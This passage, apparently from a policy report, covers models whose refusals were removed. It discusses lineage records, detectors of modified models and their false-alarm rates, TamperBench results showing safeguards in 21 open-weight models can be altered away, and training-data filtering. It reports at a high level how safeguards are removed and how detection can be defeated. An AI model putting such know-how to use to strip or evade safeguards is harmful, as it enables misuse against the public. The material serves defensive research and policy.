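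The signature doesn't cover a compressed copy, because compression changes the file. A redistributor would have to sign the new file and add a record of which original it came from and what changed. If everyone did this, a hospital could follow the records back to the original developer and see that somebody had removed the refusals.

Such records help people who want to know what they are using or to give others accurate information. They don't stop anyone from uploading a model without them, and the weights work just as well. A missing record is also weak grounds for suspicion as long as most models on Hugging Face don't name a parent model. A signature only shows who made a statement, so a publisher can still sign a false description.

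### Finding modified models that nobody labeled

Some modified models have no warning or obvious keyword on their pages, and testing every model for refusals would be slow. Lin and colleagues estimated that installing a model takes at least ten minutes, so installing the 700,000 models on Hugging Face in June 2024 would have taken one computer more than 13 years.

Instead, they used their graph of related models and datasets to estimate whether unlabeled models have safeguards. Their software represents each page as a list of numbers and combines it with the lists for linked models and datasets. It learns from labeled examples how much weight to give each link.

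The links between models seem to matter more than the datasets, since removing the datasets lowered accuracy only from 98.9 to 98.3 percent. The method wrongly flagged one of Meta's safety-trained models because the model's page warned about unpredictable answers, and it sometimes missed models or datasets that were linked mostly to safety-trained ones.

The accuracy figures may be too high for poorly described models. Lin and colleagues took their labels from pages that stated clearly whether a model had safeguards, and those are the easiest pages to classify. The method also depends on uploaders naming parent models and datasets. Combining it with a weight-based lineage test could supply some of the links that uploaders leave out.

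Hugging Face's own labels are much less complete. Only 16.5 percent of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues identified carried a warning that they were not for all audiences.

### Why an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a hub hosts 2 million models, of which 12,360 are relevant (the number of repositories 10a Labs found). Suppose also that a test catches 99 percent of the relevant models and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. It would correctly flag about 12,236 models and wrongly flag about 19,876 of the other 1,987,640. Only 38 percent of the roughly 32,100 flagged models would be relevant.

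The problem is that relevant models are rare, so even a small error rate among the rest produces many mistakes. A tenfold improvement in the false-alarm rate would solve most of it:

| Relevant models caught | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 12,236 | 19,876 | 38% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 12,236 | 1,988 | 86% |
| 90% | 11% | 11,124 | 218,640 | 5% |

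The last row uses results from a real test. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compared a model's weights and internal activity with those of its original to detect whether somebody had removed its refusals. The test covered 57 modified models and 37 harmless variants. When it had not been calibrated on a model's family, it caught 90 percent of the modified models and wrongly flagged 11 percent of the harmless variants. With only 37 harmless variants, the actual false-alarm rate could be from about 3 to 22 percent.

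Hurtado recommends using the test to decide which models a person should review, not to reject models automatically. The test requires a trustworthy copy of the original model, ideally one whose hash the developer has signed. A determined uploader can defeat the test.

A hub could reduce false alarms by running a second test on the flagged models. If that test had the same 99 and 1 percent rates and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 98 percent of the models flagged by both would be relevant. In practice, both tests may misclassify the same unusual models, so the improvement would be smaller.

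The hub could also test only models found by a keyword search. With the 17,727 candidates from the 10a Labs search, a 1 percent false-alarm rate would produce only about 54 mistakes. But the hub would miss the unlabeled models that the test is supposed to find. Starting with the known relatives of modified models, as Lin and colleagues did, seems a better compromise.

### Safeguards trained to survive alteration

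Tamper resistance means training a model so that its safeguards keep working after someone alters the weights. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an alteration during training and adjusts the model so that it refuses more reliably afterward. Another approach disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful requests, so that its answers tend to be incoherent even if it doesn't refuse.

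In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They counted an alteration only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning.

The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the nonprofit FAR.AI, altered all 21 models. Each model's worst score was above 0.74. Five of them were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist such changes.

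The most successful of those five reduced the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only about 18 percent on the general test, compared with 45 percent for the ordinary Llama model. Some of the loss came from not following the requested answer format, but most came from wrong answers. A developer would have little reason to publish a model that had lost that much ability for a small gain in protection.

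Hossain and colleagues also ran their own tests of seven defenses on three models. No defense withstood all the tests while preserving the model's abilities. Some did better against a deliberately weakened attack. One defense cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned it for that purpose. Such a defense might reduce accidental damage or discourage a half-hearted effort, but a published model has to withstand the most capable person who downloads it.

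University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as some of the most popular available, but they had between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable open-weight models. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter. The study included no model as large as GLM-5.3, but the results give little reason to expect its refusals to be harder to remove.

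Developers' claims about tamper resistance also need checking. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often reported resistance to thousands of steps of harmful retraining, but outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. Removing refusals from such a model would make it answer dangerous questions, but its answers would contain little dangerous information.

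In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their test case was biology knowledge related to weapons, which they measured with questions that stand in for more dangerous information.

Their filter first searched each document for a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained enough of them. For the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, which was 8.42 percent of the main training set. For a milder version, they had a small AI model review the flagged documents in the final stage of training and put back the harmless ones. This reduced the share removed at that stage from 9.36 to 4.96 percent. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

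The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On the version of the biology test that was hardest to answer by guessing, they did no better than chance. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related text. The models still resisted substantially, withstanding over ten times as much retraining as models protected by earlier methods.

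O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for someone who already has the equipment and expertise. They think finding suitable text may be the larger obstacle. Their own material came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests.

Filtering also has limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. Adding a second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood every test. The models were also much less capable than the leading ones, and multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

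The approach works for specific knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. It probably does little to prevent abusive text, which requires no specialist knowledge. Hacking is also likely to be difficult to prevent this way, since much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming and security knowledge.

### Who must act, and what it costs lawful users

| Measure | Who must act | Cost to lawful users |
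|---|---|---|
| Lineage tests | Hubs | Mistaken matches and less anonymity for uploaders |
| A mark for each recipient | The organization sharing the model | Little, if the marks don't affect answers |
| Signatures and lineage records | Developers and everyone who republishes a model | Extra work, especially for hobbyists |
| Tamper-resistant refusals | The original developer, before release | Weaker models, and less freedom to adapt or study them |
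| Training-data filtering | The original developer, before training | Less help with legitimate biology |

Hubs could run lineage tests with a manageable amount of computing. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights. If that were typical, 100 computers could check all 2.9 million models in about 40 days. Reviewing the results would be harder. At ten minutes per flag, one employee would need more than two and a half years to review the 32,100 flags in the example.

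Tamper-resistant refusals, if they worked, would also hinder some of the lawful organizations that modify models. A penetration-testing firm could no longer remove a model's refusals, so it would have to choose a model with weaker ones or apply for vetted access. A laboratory that studies safeguards might not be able to run its experiments.

A filtered model can still use information in a prompt, so filtering restricts lawful users less than it first appears. A vaccine laboratory, for example, could give the model the papers it needs for its work. A malicious user could do the same, but only after finding the information.

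The original developer has to pay for both tamper resistance and filtering, and neither can be added to copies that people already have. If Z.ai filtered the training data for its next model, for example, anyone who wanted the missing knowledge could keep using GLM-5.3. Filtering also has limited benefit if a competitor publishes an equally capable model without it.
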